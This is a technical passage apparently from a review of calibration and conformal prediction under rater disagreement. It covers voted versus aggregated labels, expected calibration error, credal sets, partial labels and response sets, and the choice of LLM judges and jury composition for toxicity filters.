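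The researchers set a coverage target of 73 percent because the model's three most probable conditions included the voted one in 72.6 percent of cases. Calibrating on voted labels met the target for voted coverage, but aggregated coverage was only 62 percent. Monte Carlo conformal prediction, with ten draws per case, raised aggregated coverage to an average of 73 percent over 100 random splits of the data. The prediction sets grew from a mean of 2.66 conditions to 4.57. The smaller sets sometimes omitted conditions that the experts considered quite plausible, including melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

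Both methods use the same scores from the same model and differ only in their thresholds. Voted coverage rose along with aggregated coverage, and the gap between them stayed about the same. Calibrating on votes with a sufficiently higher target would have produced the same larger sets, but the expert rankings were needed to find out how much higher. The rankings could not change the order in which conditions enter a set, because that depends on the model. If a model gives a minority diagnosis a very low score, the sets must become very large before they include it.

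The 11-point gap is specific to this collection of cases, on which experts disagreed a great deal. Voted and aggregated coverage are almost the same on tasks where raters nearly always agree, as Stutz and colleagues say of the standard image dataset CIFAR-10.

### Confidence scores

Many systems report a confidence score instead of a set of labels. A filter might call a message harmful with 90 percent confidence, and the usual test is whether such predictions are correct 90 percent of the time. The most common summary of this test is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin.

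Accuracy here usually means agreement with the majority of raters. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows that, under this definition, a classifier that reports the exact rater distribution for every example fails the calibration test when raters disagree. In the population of 60 percent unanimous and 40 percent split texts, such a classifier has 100 percent confidence on the first group and 70 percent on the second. It always picks the majority label, so its accuracy is 100 percent on both groups and its ECE is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. To bring its ECE to zero, it would have to report 100 percent confidence on the split texts, where three in ten raters gave the other answer.

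Baan and colleagues confirmed the problem on ChaosNLI, a collection of English sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people judged whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The collection includes only pairs on which at most three of five earlier raters had agreed, so disagreement is much more frequent than in ordinary text. A classifier that reported the recorded votes had an ECE of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, a language model trained on the task.

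They propose instead to compare the two distributions example by example. Their strictest measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and recorded shares. If a model predicts 90/10 and the raters split 70/30, the distance is 0.2. A popular correction called temperature scaling cut RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03 but reduced the mean distance only from 0.26 to 0.22. It improved the worst predictions but worsened some that had been nearly perfect. The test favored the correction, since the researchers tuned it on the test data.

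Temperature scaling divides a model's raw scores by a number T before converting them into probabilities. A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and a T below 1 makes them more extreme. The standard way to choose T is to minimize the average of −log c over a calibration set, where c is the probability the model gives to the recorded label.

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, explain why voted labels bias that choice. On two-label texts with a 70/30 split, the vote always records the majority label, so −log c keeps falling until c reaches 1. If the recorded labels follow the raters instead, the average loss is

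−0.7 log c − 0.3 log(1 − c),

which is lowest at c = 0.7. Disputed texts therefore push T down under voted labels even when the model is already too confident about them. The proof holds for texts on which the model gives the majority label a higher probability than the share of raters who chose it. A further result is that the error grows with the amount of disagreement, on the assumption that the model's confidence is unrelated to how much people disagree. Both results concern individual examples, and neither is a theorem about the ECE of a whole population.

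Tao and colleagues illustrate the effect with a simulation of three clusters of points, in which raters were unanimous on the outer two and split 70/30 on the middle one. Temperature scaling on voted labels chose T = 0.62, which made the model more confident. The correction appeared to work when checked only against votes, because the ECE fell from 3.25 to 1.11 percent, but the ECE rose from 6.26 to 9.64 percent when measured against labels drawn from the rater distribution. Two other standard corrections gave almost the same result.

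They then tested two models on each of four benchmarks. The table gives the ECE for one model per benchmark, in percent, measured against labels drawn from the rater distribution. The "flexible" correction has many adjustable numbers, while temperature scaling has one.

| Benchmark | Temperature, voted labels | Flexible, voted labels | Temperature, one random rating per example | Flexible, full rater distribution |
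|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H (photographs, about 51 raters) | 4.29 | 4.46 | 1.45 | 1.25 |
| ChaosNLI (sentence pairs, 100 raters) | 10.55 | 11.55 | 2.82 | 2.57 |
| ISIC 2019 (skin images, simulated raters) | 18.72 | 20.03 | 10.09 | 8.35 |
| DermaMNIST (skin images, simulated raters) | 22.25 | 23.02 | 5.07 | 3.94 |

With voted labels, the more flexible correction did slightly worse than temperature scaling in seven of the eight settings. Changing the labels helped far more than changing the method. The two rows with real raters are the better evidence. Tao and colleagues generated the skin-image ratings from a table of how often doctors confuse one condition with another, so every image of the same condition has the same expected split, however clear the picture is. They warn against relying on the absolute numbers for the two benchmarks without real raters.

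The column for one rating per example is the most useful to anyone with a limited budget. In all eight settings, using one rating per example came within 0.6 percentage points of temperature scaling on the full distribution. Both this and conformal prediction with m = 1 work because one answer from a randomly chosen rater is a fair draw from the rater distribution. A company that can afford 1,000 ratings will usually get a steadier threshold from 1,000 texts rated once than from 100 texts rated ten times, because ten ratings of one text partly repeat each other. However, the company must assign raters at random, and it won't learn which texts people dispute.

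Tao and colleagues also tried to do without individual ratings. Their method softens each voted label by spreading a small share of its probability equally over all labels. The model's average uncertainty about the voted labels determines the size of that share. For the models in the table, this worked about as well as one rating per example, apart from a somewhat larger error on the sentence pairs. For the second model on the ISIC images, the ECE fell only from 17.04 to 15.49 percent. The method assumes that a model's uncertainty roughly matches the disagreement among people, and nobody can check this from the voted labels alone.

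Tao and colleagues know of Baan and colleagues' objection but still use the ECE, measured against sampled labels. This fixes the original fault, because a classifier that reports the rater distribution now passes. But the ECE still averages over examples. Suppose a model reports 70 percent confidence for two texts, one with a 90/10 split and one with a 50/50 split. Its confidence is right on average, so this ECE is zero, but the total variation distance is 0.2 for each text. A person who acts on the score for a single message needs total variation distance, the stricter measure, which requires many ratings of the same example.

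### Covering the whole distribution

A prediction set may contain both "harmful" and "harmless" either because there is good evidence that raters would split evenly or because there is almost no evidence of how they would respond. A credal set, which is a set of probability distributions, can represent this difference. In the first case it might contain all distributions in which 40 to 60 percent of raters say "harmful", and in the second all those in which 5 to 95 percent do.

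Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors*, build such sets by treating the rater distribution as the label. For each calibration example, they compute a distance, such as total variation, between a model's predicted distribution and the recorded one. The credal set for a new text contains every distribution within a fixed radius of the model's prediction. With 19 calibration examples and α = 0.1, that radius is the 18th smallest distance. By the usual ranking argument, the set contains the text's own distribution with probability at least 1 − α.

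Suppose the radius is 0.2 and the model predicts 55 percent harmful, 30 percent borderline and 15 percent harmless. In every distribution in the set, between 35 and 75 percent of raters then say "harmful". If the set contains the true distribution, the raters disagree about this text. A guarantee about single labels can't support that conclusion. On 3,113 pairs from ChaosNLI, with 500 for calibration and 500 for testing, average coverage over ten random splits matched or exceeded the target coverage.

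A recorded distribution is only an estimate of opinion in the population. If 30 percent of a population would call a text harmful, the share in a random panel of five has a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, against less than 5 for a panel of 100. The guarantee covers the shares that a panel of the same size would record. Javanmardi and colleagues prove a version for the underlying distribution, but it requires a known limit on how much the panel's error can change the distances. They describe choosing that limit in practice as an open problem.

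Their simulations are more encouraging. When they replaced each true distribution with the shares from 1, 5, 10 or 100 draws, coverage of the true distribution still reached the target in almost all cases, even with one draw. This is because noisy distributions lie further from the predictions and so lead to a larger radius, which also means that the sets are vague when there are few raters. The method is also hard to apply to more than a handful of labels, because the sets have no simple formula and the computer has to approximate them point by point.

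Caprio, Stutz and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth*, define the set differently. For each candidate distribution over the labels, they average the labels' conformity scores, weighted by that distribution, and keep the distribution if the average is high enough. As before, with probability at least 1 − α, the set contains the distribution obtained by aggregating the experts' opinions.

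They also turn the result into a set of labels, the smallest one that has probability at least 1 − δ under every distribution they kept. This set contains a label drawn from the rater distribution with probability at least (1 − δ)(1 − α), which is 90.25 percent when both error rates are 5 percent.

A drawback of this construction for disputed cases is that the set can show that raters might disagree but, unlike a set built on distance, can never rule out that they all agree. A weighted average of scores is highest when all the weight is on the label with the highest score, so any set that contains at least one distribution also contains the one in which every rater picks that label. With the model's probabilities of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15 as scores, unanimous agreement on "harmful" averages 0.55, while the model's own prediction averages only 0.415. Caprio and colleagues suggest measuring the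 disagreement inherent in a case by the lowest entropy (a measure of spread) of any distribution in the set, but with this score the lowest entropy is always zero.

### Opinion and truth

The main objection to calibrating on the spread of opinion is that a system can cover what people think and still miss what is true. If 95 raters in 100 miss a coded threat, a system with excellent aggregated coverage can leave "harmful" out of the set every time, just as it can with voted labels. The method also treats careless clicks the same as considered dissent. If one answer in twenty is a slip, those slips are part of the target, and the sets grow to cover them. Baan and colleagues accept that separating real disagreement from such noise is an important unsolved problem.

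Stutz and colleagues reply that nobody observes labels from the true distribution, so a guarantee about the labels that experts would assign, combined by a stated rule, is "the best one can hope for". They add that calibrating on votes requires the same kind of assumptions but leaves them unstated. This convincingly answers people who prefer voted labels, because a voted label is also a summary of opinion and discards more of what the raters said.

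It is less convincing as a reason to equate opinion with truth. In medicine the two can differ even if every doctor is excellent. Suppose that among patients whose skin looks a certain way, 60 percent have eczema and 40 percent have psoriasis. Any competent doctor allowed only one answer will say eczema, so the experts will be unanimous although the true distribution is 60/40. Sets calibrated on their answers would be too small, and consulting more doctors would not help. Stutz and colleagues note that as more experts are added, the shares of their answers approach the true distribution only if each answer is a draw from that distribution. Doctors who choose the likelier diagnosis don't answer this way. Letting them rank several conditions captures some of their uncertainty, but the weights of 1 and 1/2 are a convention, not measured frequencies.

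It is hard to say what the true distribution would be for a disputed joke. There is no group of identical jokes of which 30 percent prove harmful on examination. Caprio and colleagues mention a tradition in statistics, associated with Bruno de Finetti, in which probabilities only express somebody's judgment. They write that, on this view, it makes no sense to ask for a guarantee that a set contains the true distribution.

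The view doesn't depend on moral questions having right answers, because the share of a stated reference population who would call a joke harmful is a fact about those people either way, like a poll result. Under this view, 90 percent aggregated coverage means that if one picks a text and a member of the population at random, the prediction set will contain that person's answer at least nine times in ten. This is useful to a company that wants to predict how its users will react to what a filter lets through. A regulator can't use the bound to determine whether the filter lets through things that nobody should have to read.

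The poll also needs a population, and very different populations may produce the same vote shares. Baan and colleagues point out that a single collection of votes can contain subpopulations that the combined distribution does not represent. A 50/50 split may come from two confident camps or from one group of people who all find the case hard. In ChaosNLI, raters who felt uncertain were instructed to choose the category they thought best. Some of the recorded disagreement may therefore come from people who would have accepted two of the three answers if they could have selected both.

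## The view that more than one answer can be acceptable

A rater who must tick "harmful" or "harmless" may think that both answers are reasonable. If she ticks one and a colleague who shares her opinion ticks the other, the record shows a disagreement that does not exist. On the third view of the label, the record should contain every acceptable answer.

Many of the questions that companies put to raters clearly have more than one acceptable answer. Two people who hesitate between 3 and 4 on a five-point helpfulness scale are not in conflict, and a fair summary of a political dispute can begin with either side's case. It is less clear that more than one answer is acceptable when the answer decides whether a text gets through a filter.

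### Two readings of a set

A set such as {harmful, borderline} can mean two things. It may be a partial label, meaning that one member is right but nobody knows which. For example, a doctor who has ruled out everything except eczema and psoriasis could write down both, and a biopsy might later show which one the patient has. Or it may be a response set, which lists every answer that one rater considers reasonable, with no single right answer left to discover.

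The two readings differ in what counts as an error. If the record contains both "borderline" and "harmful", a system that answers "borderline" has made a mistake under the first reading when the right answer is "harmful", but not under the second, where either label is acceptable.

People also build sets by pooling raters' votes. If one rater firmly says "harmful" and another firmly says "harmless", the pooled set contains both answers. It can serve as a partial label if one of the raters is right, but it would misrepresent both raters if used as a response set, because each rejects the other's answer.

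### Calibrating when one unknown candidate is right

Javanmardi, Sale and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Partially Labeled Data*, extend split conformal prediction to partial labels. They assume that the right answer is always somewhere in the recorded set, and that the examples with their unknown right answers are exchangeable. Each calibration example now has several labels whose probabilities could serve as its score. Suppose the record for a message is {harmful, borderline} and the model gives 0.55 to harmful, 0.30 to borderline and 0.15 to harmless. There are four obvious scores:

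- the lowest probability in the set, 0.30;
- all of them, so that 0.30 and 0.55 both go into the list of calibration scores;
- their average, 0.425;
- the highest, 0.55.

Only the lowest probability preserves coverage of the right answer without further conditions. The right answer is in the set, so the lowest probability in the set can't exceed the right answer's. Every calibration score is therefore at or below the score the right answer would have given, and so is the threshold. As a result, the prediction sets contain everything they would have contained if the right answers had been used for calibration.

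Using all the probabilities also works if the model is good enough. The proof requires that a threshold computed from the right answers alone would be at least 0.5, so the model must give the right answer at least half the probability on roughly a fraction 1 − α of the calibration examples. On those examples, the wrong candidates get at most half the probability. Most of the extra scores therefore fall below the threshold and lower it, which is the safe direction. The proof also requires the error rate α to be at most a quarter and, with a large calibration set, at most about one divided by the number of labels.

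The proof for the average requires the model to give the right answer a probability of at least 1/2 when the set has two candidates, at least 1/3 when it has three, and so on, for every calibration example. Javanmardi and colleagues call this demanding. They offer no guarantee for the highest probability, which amounts to calibrating on whichever candidate the model prefers. If the model confidently prefers a wrong one, that counts as a success in the calibration.

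They compared the scores at a target of 90 percent coverage. They added false candidate labels to some ordinary image collections, either at random or by using labels that a second classifier rated as plausible. Other collections already had partial labels. The table gives the average number of labels in a prediction set, with coverage of the right answer in brackets.

| Data (number of possible labels) | Lowest | All | Average | Highest |
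|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing images, few random false candidates (10) | 10.0 (100%) | 8.1 (100%) | 1.1 (91%) | 1.0 (88%) |
| Clothing images, plausible false candidates (10) | 6.4 (100%) | 3.5 (99%) | 1.1 (87%) | 0.9 (77%) |
| BirdSong (13) | 13.0 (100%) | 9.8 (99%) | 2.1 (89%) | 1.6 (84%) |
| MSRCv2 (23) | 21.4 (99%) | 18.2 (97%) | 2.9 (66%) | 2.2 (63%) |
| Soccer Player (171) | 150.3 (99%) | 137.8 (98%) | 20.7 (75%) | 16.1 (73%) |
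| Yahoo!News (219) | 122.8 (99%) | 48.1 (99%) | 2.9 (87%) | 2.5 (84%) |

The recorded sets averaged only two or three candidates, yet the safe score returned most of the possible labels. In the first row, it returned all ten labels for every image. Each of those images had at least one false candidate, and an accurate model gives a randomly chosen false label a probability near zero. The threshold therefore also drops to nearly zero and every label is included, a problem that gets worse as the model improves.

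The random false candidates in the first row, where averaging looks good, represent human hesitation poorly, because raters hesitate between answers that each have some merit. The second row is closer to this, and there averaging already includes the right answer less than 90 percent of the time. On MSRCv2 it misses the right answer a third of the time.

### Covering at least one acceptable answer

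A better score would not solve the problem. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues prove in *Predictive Inference with Weak Supervision* (2022) that any method that learns only from partial labels, and guarantees 90 percent coverage of the right answer for every possible distribution, must produce large prediction sets. The recorded sets look the same whichever member is right, so the guarantee must hold even when the right answer is always the member the method is least likely to include. On average, the method must therefore include even that member at least 90 percent of the time. If every recorded set has four or more members, the prediction sets must average at least 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 labels. With a large calibration set and a fixed threshold, the prediction set must contain the entire recorded set in at least 90 percent of cases.

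Cauchois and colleagues therefore use a weaker guarantee, which they call weak coverage. It requires the prediction set to contain at least one member of the recorded set with probability 1 − α. They describe it as necessary because, without assumptions about how the recorded sets arise, prediction sets small enough to be informative cannot meet the stronger guarantee.

Their method uses the highest probability in the recorded set as the score. This is the right choice for weak coverage, although it gave no guarantee for the unknown right answer. A prediction set contains some member of the recorded set if and only if the member with the highest probability passes the threshold, so the usual argument about ranks applies to that probability. With a threshold of 0.5, the message recorded as {harmful, borderline} counts as covered, since "harmful" has a probability of 0.55.

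This proof also applies to response sets, in which a rater lists every answer she finds reasonable, because it doesn't depend on a single answer being right. Suppose a company picks one rater at random for each calibration text and collects her response set. Then, with probability at least 90 percent, the prediction set for a new text will contain at least one answer that a new randomly chosen rater finds reasonable. Drawing a single label from the rater distribution gives a similar guarantee, but the prediction set then has to contain the one answer the rater chose.

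In one experiment, Cauchois and colleagues simulated a question with ten possible answers, each with a noisy penalty. The answer with the lowest penalty was the right one, and all answers below a randomly drawn cut-off counted as good enough. They generated 10,000 cases, used a fifth of them for calibration, aimed for 95 percent coverage and repeated everything 20 times. The weak methods were calibrated only on the sets of good-enough answers, while a standard conformal method was calibrated on the right answers. When the noise was high, the weak methods produced sets up to three times smaller than the standard method's. These smaller sets met the 95 percent target for good-enough answers, but their coverage of the right answer fell well below it, so they don't suit someone who needs the right answer.

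Weak coverage also changes which answers belong in a small set. For example, a chatbot might answer a delicate question plainly, answer it with a warning, or refuse. In this illustration, which takes its percentages from an abstract example by Cauchois and colleagues, 30 percent of raters would accept an answer with or without a warning, and 25 percent would accept a warning or a refusal. Another 20 percent would accept only a plain answer, 15 percent only a refusal, and 10 percent only a warning. The warning is the most widely accepted response, at 65 percent, but the smallest set that satisfies 90 percent of raters consists of the plain answer and the refusal. Pairing the warning with the plain answer satisfies 85 percent, and pairing it with the refusal satisfies 80 percent.

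So a set can satisfy nearly everyone by including two opposed answers and leaving out the compromise. That may be fine if a person then picks from the set, but a chatbot that must send one reply can satisfy at most 65 percent of these raters.

### Pruning the candidates

A different way to get smaller sets is to remove implausible candidates from the record. Fuchs and Kalinke (2025), in *Partial-Label Learning with Conformal Candidate Cleaning*, do this while training a classifier, in a loop:

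1. Train the classifier for one round on four fifths of the partially labelled data.
2. Let it predict labels for the remaining fifth, and calibrate a conformal threshold on those predictions as if they were right.
3. Delete from each training example's record every candidate outside its conformal set, unless nothing would be left.
4. Train again on the pruned records.

They measured accuracy after adding the idea to six existing training methods, using twelve datasets. Three of the methods improved clearly. The best of them, CroSel, was significantly better than its rivals in 49 of 72 comparisons, up from 36. The other three hardly changed. Accuracy rose in some individual tests and fell in others. For example, with pruning, the method PRODEN rose from 87.2 to 91.6 percent accuracy on handwritten digits but fell from 86.4 to 85.3 percent on the image dataset CIFAR-10.

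Fuchs and Kalinke prove that conformal sets contain the most probable label at an adjusted error rate even when they are calibrated on the model's own predictions, which looks circular. The proof assumes that the right answer is always among the candidates, that the family of models includes the ideal classifier, and that training leads towards that classifier. The last assumption requires that no wrong label accompanies the right one every time. The proof also needs a technical condition that limits the variation in the model's losses. The adjustment contains unknown constants, so in practice they replace it with the average probability the model gives to labels outside the recorded sets, a sensible rule of thumb that the theorem doesn't cover.

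The assumptions suit a bird recording with three possible species but fit contested judgments badly. If raters always list "borderline" alongside "harmful", the condition about accompanying labels fails, and no one can tell from the records which of the two is right. If both are acceptable, the loop deletes an acceptable answer because the model gives it a low probability. The method also requires at least three possible labels, because a record listing both answers to a yes/no question gives the classifier no information.

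### From a response set to a forced choice

Most existing ratings are forced choices, so it matters how much we can learn from them about which answers raters find acceptable. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) model this relationship to check LLM judges against people. In their model, a rater has a stable response set, the answers she would consistently endorse when working carefully. Slips of attention may turn it into a different, observed response set. If the form allows only one answer, she then picks one from the observed set.

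For a single text, let θ be the list of shares of the population holding each stable response set. A matrix E gives the chance of each observed set for each stable one, and a matrix F gives the chance of each single answer for each observed set. The shares of forced choices are then

O = F(Eθ).

The model assumes that, on a given text, every rater has the same chances of making a mistake and the same habits in choosing between answers they accept. E is much like the table of error rates in Dawid and Skene's model. F is new and describes the choices between accepted answers, which aren't mistakes because a rater who accepts both answers can properly tick either.

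Take a text that 20 percent of raters consider only harmful, 40 percent consider only harmless and 40 percent could call either. Ignore slips, and suppose that raters who accept both answers tick "harmful" one time in five. The forced choices come out at

0.20 + 0.40 × 0.2 = 0.28,

or 28 percent harmful. But 60 percent of raters would accept "harmful" as an answer. A company that treats a text as harmful when at least half of its raters do would let this one through on the basis of forced choices and block it on the basis of response sets.

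Adding raters won't show how many people accept both answers, because the same split of 28 to 72 also arises when 28 percent accept only "harmful", 72 percent accept only "harmless" and nobody accepts both. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even if raters make no mistakes, forced choices can identify the share of raters with each response set (the answers a rater finds reasonable) only if the form has a separate option for each possible set. For a yes/no question, it is enough to add "maybe" and tell raters to tick it whenever both answers seem reasonable. A five-point scale has 31 possible non-empty sets, so it is easier to let raters tick several boxes.

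In their simulations, one rating per item on a form with the extra option was as useful for choosing an LLM judge as three ratings on a form without it. Raters' slips mattered less than expected because they affected only the human ratings, and so tended to penalize all the judges alike, whereas forced choices also affected how each judge answered. The usual checks became unreliable when people and LLMs resolved the same hesitation in opposite directions, for example when people were inclined to tick "toxic" and the LLM was inclined not to. Researchers can't detect this from forced choices alone.

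### Choosing a judge for toxicity

Guerdan and colleagues then applied the model to Civil Comments, a public collection of online comments that people rated for toxicity. They used five commercial LLMs as candidate judges. The collection contains only forced choices, from which the researchers could recover three options: "very toxic", "toxic", and a combined category of "not toxic" and "hard to say". They could not observe how likely raters in the combined category were to also accept "toxic", so they repeated the analysis for several values of this probability, which they called β.

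A comment counted as toxic if at least half of raters would accept that label. The researchers measured each judge's consistency, which is how often its decision to allow or suppress a comment matched the one the human population would make. They then compared which judge a company would choose under different selection methods. The usual method picks the judge that most often agrees with the majority of forced choices. An alternative picks the judge whose response-set shares have the smallest average squared difference from the human ones.

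| Method of selection | β = 0 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority | Claude Sonnet 3.5, 61% | Claude Sonnet 3.5, 66% | Claude Sonnet 3.5, 68% | Claude Sonnet 3.5, 55% | Claude Sonnet 3.5, 42% |
| Closest response-set shares | Mistral Small, 6% | Mistral Small, 26% | Mistral Small, 52% | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 79% | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 96% |
| Highest consistency | Claude Sonnet 3.5, 61% | Claude Sonnet 3.5, 66% | Claude Sonnet 3.5, 68% | Mistral Small, 84% | Mistral Small, 100% |

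At β = 0.3, the usual method picks a judge with 55 percent consistency when one with 84 percent was available. The paper's headline claim that standard validation can choose a judge that performs 34 percent worse comes from this gap, since 55 is about 34 percent below 84. The gap is wider at β = 0.4.

The result supports a narrower conclusion than the headline suggests. When β is 0.2 or less, the usual method finds the best judge, and comparing response-set shares finds a very poor one. The method a company should prefer therefore depends on β, which nobody had measured. The table is a good reason to collect response sets, but it isn't evidence of what the raters of these comments found acceptable.

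A higher β also makes the human standard much stricter, so more comments count as toxic. If a share p of raters ticked one of the toxic options, and all of them would accept "toxic", the total share who accept it is p + β(1 − p). For this to reach one half, p must be at least 50 percent when β = 0, about 29 percent when β = 0.3 and about 17 percent when β = 0.4. Mistral Small's results would fit a judge that flags nearly every comment, which is almost always wrong when few comments count as toxic and almost always right when nearly all do.

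The conference version of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), expands it to 11 rating tasks and nine commercial LLMs. Its main diagnosis is still that people and LLMs choose differently when more than one answer seems acceptable but they have to pick one, and this finding no longer depends on one collection of comments. The largest shortfall it reports is 31 percent, but the typical shortfall is smaller.

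### When the question gets vaguer

A yes/no question about harm shows a problem with the permissive view. Suppose a system gives one verdict on whether each of 99 calibration texts threatens somebody with violence. Raters find exactly one answer reasonable for each text, and the system gets 15 wrong. The risk-control calculation gives (15 + 1)/100 = 0.16, which exceeds α = 0.1, so the system fails.

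The company now changes the question to whether the text is harmful. Raters find both answers reasonable for 40 of the texts, including 6 of the 15 that the system got wrong, and their answers for the other 59 stay the same. If any answer in the response set counts as correct, only 9 errors remain. The calculation gives (9 + 1)/100 = 0.10, so the system passes with the same verdicts as before. If the question were so vague that raters accepted both answers for every text, a system that answered at random would make no errors.

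The vagueness of those 40 texts makes errors disappear when either label is acceptable, but it raises the error rate or enlarges the prediction sets under the other two treatments. If raters had to choose and split evenly, labels drawn from the rater distribution would count about half of the system's verdicts on these texts as errors, bringing the total number of errors to about 29. If the sets were partial labels, a method that guaranteed coverage of the right answer would have to return both labels for most of these texts.

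Calibration can make the problem worse, because all the permitted errors can fall on the clear cases. If either answer is acceptable for 60 percent of texts and the system always returns at least one, it can't be wrong on those texts. A 10 percent overall error rate then allows it to be wrong on a quarter of the remaining 40 percent.

A defender of the view can reply that this is as it should be, because if both verdicts on a text are reasonable, neither is a mistake. An examiner who accepts two different proofs of a theorem is not being lenient. That is a fair answer for any single text, but people read a certified error rate as a measure of the system, and here the rate depends largely on the wording of the question, which the company controls. Raters may also tick both boxes to save effort, or because they don't know the answer. If they don't know, the set is a partial label, meaning that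 only one of the verdicts is right, and it is wrong to count both as correct.

The simplest remedy is to calibrate separately on texts with only one acceptable answer, and to publish how many texts that leaves out. In the example, the calculation becomes (9 + 1)/60, or about 0.17, and the system fails as it did before. The bound is valid for new texts with only one acceptable answer, but nobody knows in advance which texts those are, and the bound doesn't cover the others.

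The company could also make "either is reasonable" a third label. Ordinary conformal prediction still works with three labels, and a system that labels such a text "harmful" makes an error, because it treats an open question as settled. The system in the example never uses the third label, so it would have 49 errors instead of 9. A system would need training on response sets to do better. Raters can also disagree about whether a text belongs under the third label, so the company would again have to choose a label rule.

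Any version that pools several raters also needs a rule for how many of them must accept an answer. Without one, a single lenient rater in a large panel makes every verdict acceptable. For the text that 60 percent of raters would accept as harmful and 80 percent as harmless, a cut-off of 50 percent makes both answers acceptable, 70 percent leaves only "harmless", and 90 percent leaves neither. Guerdan and colleagues treat this cut-off as a policy decision, and their use of it avoids the vanishing errors. In their toxicity study, a comment counts as toxic once enough raters accept that label, regardless of how many would also accept "not toxic". A vaguer question then makes more comments count as toxic, which makes the test harder for a lenient filter to pass but easier for one that blocks almost everything.

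Sometimes it is better to clarify the question than to accept more than one answer. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguity, where raters lack the context to tell what a speaker meant, from vagueness, where a concept such as "stereotype" is poorly defined. "I'm going to kill you" may be a threat or a remark in a video game, and raters can often tell which if they see the rest of the conversation. Vague concepts need a clearer definition, and the company can check whether a new definition has worked by counting how many texts still get both answers. A low count shows only that raters can apply the definition, and people who think it draws the line in the wrong place will be just as unhappy with the verdicts.

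## The view that a guarantee means agreement with a named group of judges

However clearly a company defines harm, it has to choose people to apply the definition. Under the fourth view of the label, that choice is part of the guarantee, and the company does not claim that the recorded labels are correct. A certified error rate is the rate at which the system disagrees with the judgment of a stated population, given a stated question and label rule. The company can use any label rule, including a majority vote, as long as it discloses the rule.

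For a filter, the full guarantee might read: "If a randomly chosen adult resident of Ireland judges a randomly chosen comment on this site under the March guidelines, the chance that the filter lets the comment through and the resident calls it harmful is at most 10 percent." An outsider can test this claim by recruiting new residents, showing them new comments and counting how often the filter lets through a comment that the resident calls harmful.

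Prediction sets allow the same kind of audit. Suppose a company calibrates its sets for 90 percent coverage on 999 comments with one rating each. An auditor then collects one rating each for 400 new comments and finds that the sets omit 16 percent of these ratings. Random variation in the two samples gives the miss rate a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. More likely, the comments, the raters or the instructions have changed since the calibration.

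### Authority from procedure

Many institutions already rely on agreed judges. The law treats a jury's verdict as settling a case if the court chose and instructed the jurors properly, and an appeal is usually about how the court ran the trial. Stutz and colleagues point out that doctors often can't establish what a patient has without invasive and expensive tests. People therefore act on the opinion of those with recognised qualifications. Facebook set up an Oversight Board whose rulings on contested posts serve as precedents. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites research suggesting that platform decisions can seem more legitimate when juries of members make them.

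Someone who loses under such a procedure can accept the result without agreeing with it. But the legal and medical examples support the view less than they seem to. A defendant either did or did not commit the act, and people trust a jury partly because they expect jurors to get such facts right. The Oversight Board is a closer parallel to rating a disputed joke, where the procedure is the only justification for the decision.

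### One filter under four label rules

A company tests a filter on 99 comments, each rated by three members of its named population. The filter passes 79 of them. Of these, 60 have no "harmful" votes, 12 have one, 5 have two and 2 have three. The 20 blocked comments add no loss, so the risk-control figure is calculated by adding one to the total loss on the other 79 and dividing the result by 100.

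| A passed comment counts as an error | Total loss | Risk-control figure | Result at α = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| if all three raters call it harmful | 2 | 0.03 | passes |
| if at least two do | 7 | 0.08 | passes |
| in proportion to the raters who do | 9⅓ | 0.103 | fails |
| if at least one does | 19 | 0.20 | fails |

The third row gives the risk for a randomly drawn rater. Its total is 12 × 1/3 + 5 × 2/3 + 2. The filter narrowly fails this rule, but blocking one more comment that got a single "harmful" vote would lower the figure to exactly 0.10. To pass the strictest rule, the filter would have to block at least ten more of the comments that somebody called harmful, and it would probably block many harmless ones too.

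The rule also has to specify the size of the panel. If 10 percent of a population would call a comment harmful, the probability that at least one of three raters does so is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. With ten raters, it is 65 percent. A company that added raters to improve its data would make the last rule much stricter and the first one more lenient.

A company loses the guarantee if it works out all four figures and then adopts a rule because the filter passes it. The proof assumes that the company fixed the rule before it saw the votes.

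### Jury learning

Gordon and colleagues built a system in which the company deploying a classifier specifies the makeup of its jury. They point out that ordinary training also favours some people's judgments, but leaves the choice of people implicit. In the dataset they used, the implicit jury was 74 percent White.

Their system classifies a new comment in three steps:

1. The company fills the seats of a jury, twelve by default, by describing the jurors, for instance six women and six men. The description can depend on the topic, with extra seats for a group that the comment concerns.
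2. A model predicts how each individual rater in the dataset would rate the comment.
3. The system draws 100 juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each jury and takes the median of those averages as the verdict.

The prediction model works much like a film recommender. It combines the text of the comment with what it has learned about each rater and the groups that person belongs to. The researchers modelled individuals because members of the same group often disagree. The dataset contains 107,620 social media comments, each rated from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. When the researchers reduced the ratings to toxic or not toxic, raters disagreed 35.9 percent of the time.

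The system can also find the smallest change in the jury's composition that would reverse a verdict. If 60 percent of women and 30 percent of men would call a comment toxic, a jury of six women and six men gives "toxic" 45 percent of the vote on average. With nine women and three men, the average rises to 52.5 percent.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design a jury for a fictional platform, and could analyse 16 of the designs. Most moderators aimed for diversity, and ten prioritised groups that the sample comments targeted. The share of non-White members in the juries was 2.9 times the share in the dataset. On average, the juries' verdicts differed from a standard classifier's on 13.6 percent of comments. The disagreement rate was higher on these comments (46.4 percent) than on the rest (37.2 percent).

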